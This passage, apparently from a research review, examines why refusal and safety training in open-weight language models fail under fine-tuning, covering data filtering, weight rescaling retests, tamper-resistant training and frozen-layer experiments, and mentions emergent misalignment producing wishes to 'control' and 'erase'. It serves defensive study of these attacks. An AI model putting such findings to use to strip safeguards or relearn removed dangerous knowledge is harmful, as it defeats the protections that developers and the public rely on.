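Another explanation is that a pretrained model can already write harmful answers, safety training suppresses them, and fine-tuning lifts the suppression without building anything new. Giordani's other comparisons support this. The version of the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave the harmful answer about the same probability as the version that had only been pretrained did. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned version favoured words such as "help", while likely continuations in the other two included "control" and "erase".

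The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because both of those versions also spread probability more evenly across possible next words in general, which makes unusual continuations of every kind more likely. Comparing the three versions on strange but harmless answers would show how much of the resemblance is specific to harmful answers.

Evidence from refusal itself is more convincing. Cao and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, found that a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones inside models that had stopped refusing. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of questions about culture, OLMo-32B refused more often after each stage of safety training, but the answers it did give were no less accurate. Safety training there seems to have blocked answers without erasing knowledge. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*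 (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav, without any fine-tuning, obtained harmful answers from models that had defences against it.

Filtering pretraining data can test this explanation because it produces a model that never had the ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all of the data and some without documents that mentioned dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering didn't reduce general ability, and the filtered models still did badly on questions about the removed subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models that had learned the material and were then trained to suppress it. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the suppression, but it didn't give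 the filtered models the missing knowledge.

What the weights already contained made a very large difference to how fast fine-tuning restored the knowledge. Spare weights alone don't explain this difference, because all these models had the same architecture and the same number of weights.

The size of that difference depends on the test. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a filtered model with a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens. But they measured how well the model predicted medical text, and it could probably get better at that by picking up vocabulary and style before it learned many facts.

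A recent retest raises a more serious doubt. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, took the models from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote their weights without changing any of their answers. They then trained each version for 293 steps on biology questions:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
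|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting removed the gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on new ones. The slowed unfiltered model did no better on new questions than the ordinary filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance may come largely from how the weights happen to be scaled. They also prove that a measure of how much information remains in a model can't guarantee slow relearning by itself.

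Their runs were much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original work, and the results varied by several points across three seeds. A fair comparison would also put the unfiltered model into the form that trains fastest. Still, the result establishes that the choice between equivalent weight settings matters for safety. Moving from one to another changes none of the model's answers, but it can change how quickly later training takes effect. The theorems in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* are based on the same fact.

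Tamper-resistant training attempts the harder task of guarding against an ability the model still has. TAR, the best-known method, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because in earlier tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Published results for such defences are hard to compare because researchers have used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models.

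This doesn't show that filtering could protect refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance. Other researchers trained models on data without toxic text, and these models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. A model can comply with a request without having been trained on harmful text.

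The explanation competes with the strong form of the redundancy claim, that spare weights can produce harmful behaviour independently of what the model already has. It still requires a weaker form, that the suppression can be lifted from more than one place in the model. When refusal collapses after fine-tuning with the lower layers frozen, changes to the upper layers must have been enough to lift the suppression. This does not require a spare copy of the harmful ability.

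### Constraints that were too weak or covered too little

The last alternative explanation is that the defence itself is too weak. If a defence restricts nothing during fine-tuning, as with Vaccine and Booster, or applies only a very weak penalty, parameter redundancy is not needed to explain why it fails.

Several comparisons show that coverage matters even when the number of weights is fixed. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, protecting a whole refusal worked far better than protecting only its first token. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, penalising 100 features instead of 20 kept emergent misalignment lower as training went on. The layer sweep with SBR and the equal-size freezing controls showed that the location of a constraint also matters.

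Capacity alone would also have predicted the wrong result when only the last layer could change. OLMo-2-13B kept refusing and Llama-3.1-8B didn't, although OLMo's last layer has about 45% more weights.

When a constraint did restrict training but still failed, it is hard to tell whether the cause was a weak constraint or redundancy in the model, because how strict a constraint has to be depends on how many ways the model can produce the behaviour. Similarly, leaving half the layers unfrozen matters only if those layers can produce the behaviour, so the claim that a freeze covered too little already assumes some redundancy.

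The two explanations do differ when a constraint never took effect. Researchers can check whether it did by measuring how much it changed the training. Lu and colleagues' weak penalty on distance would probably fail this check, whereas a freeze always passes it. The loss of refusal in partly frozen models is therefore much better evidence that the unfrozen weights could produce it.
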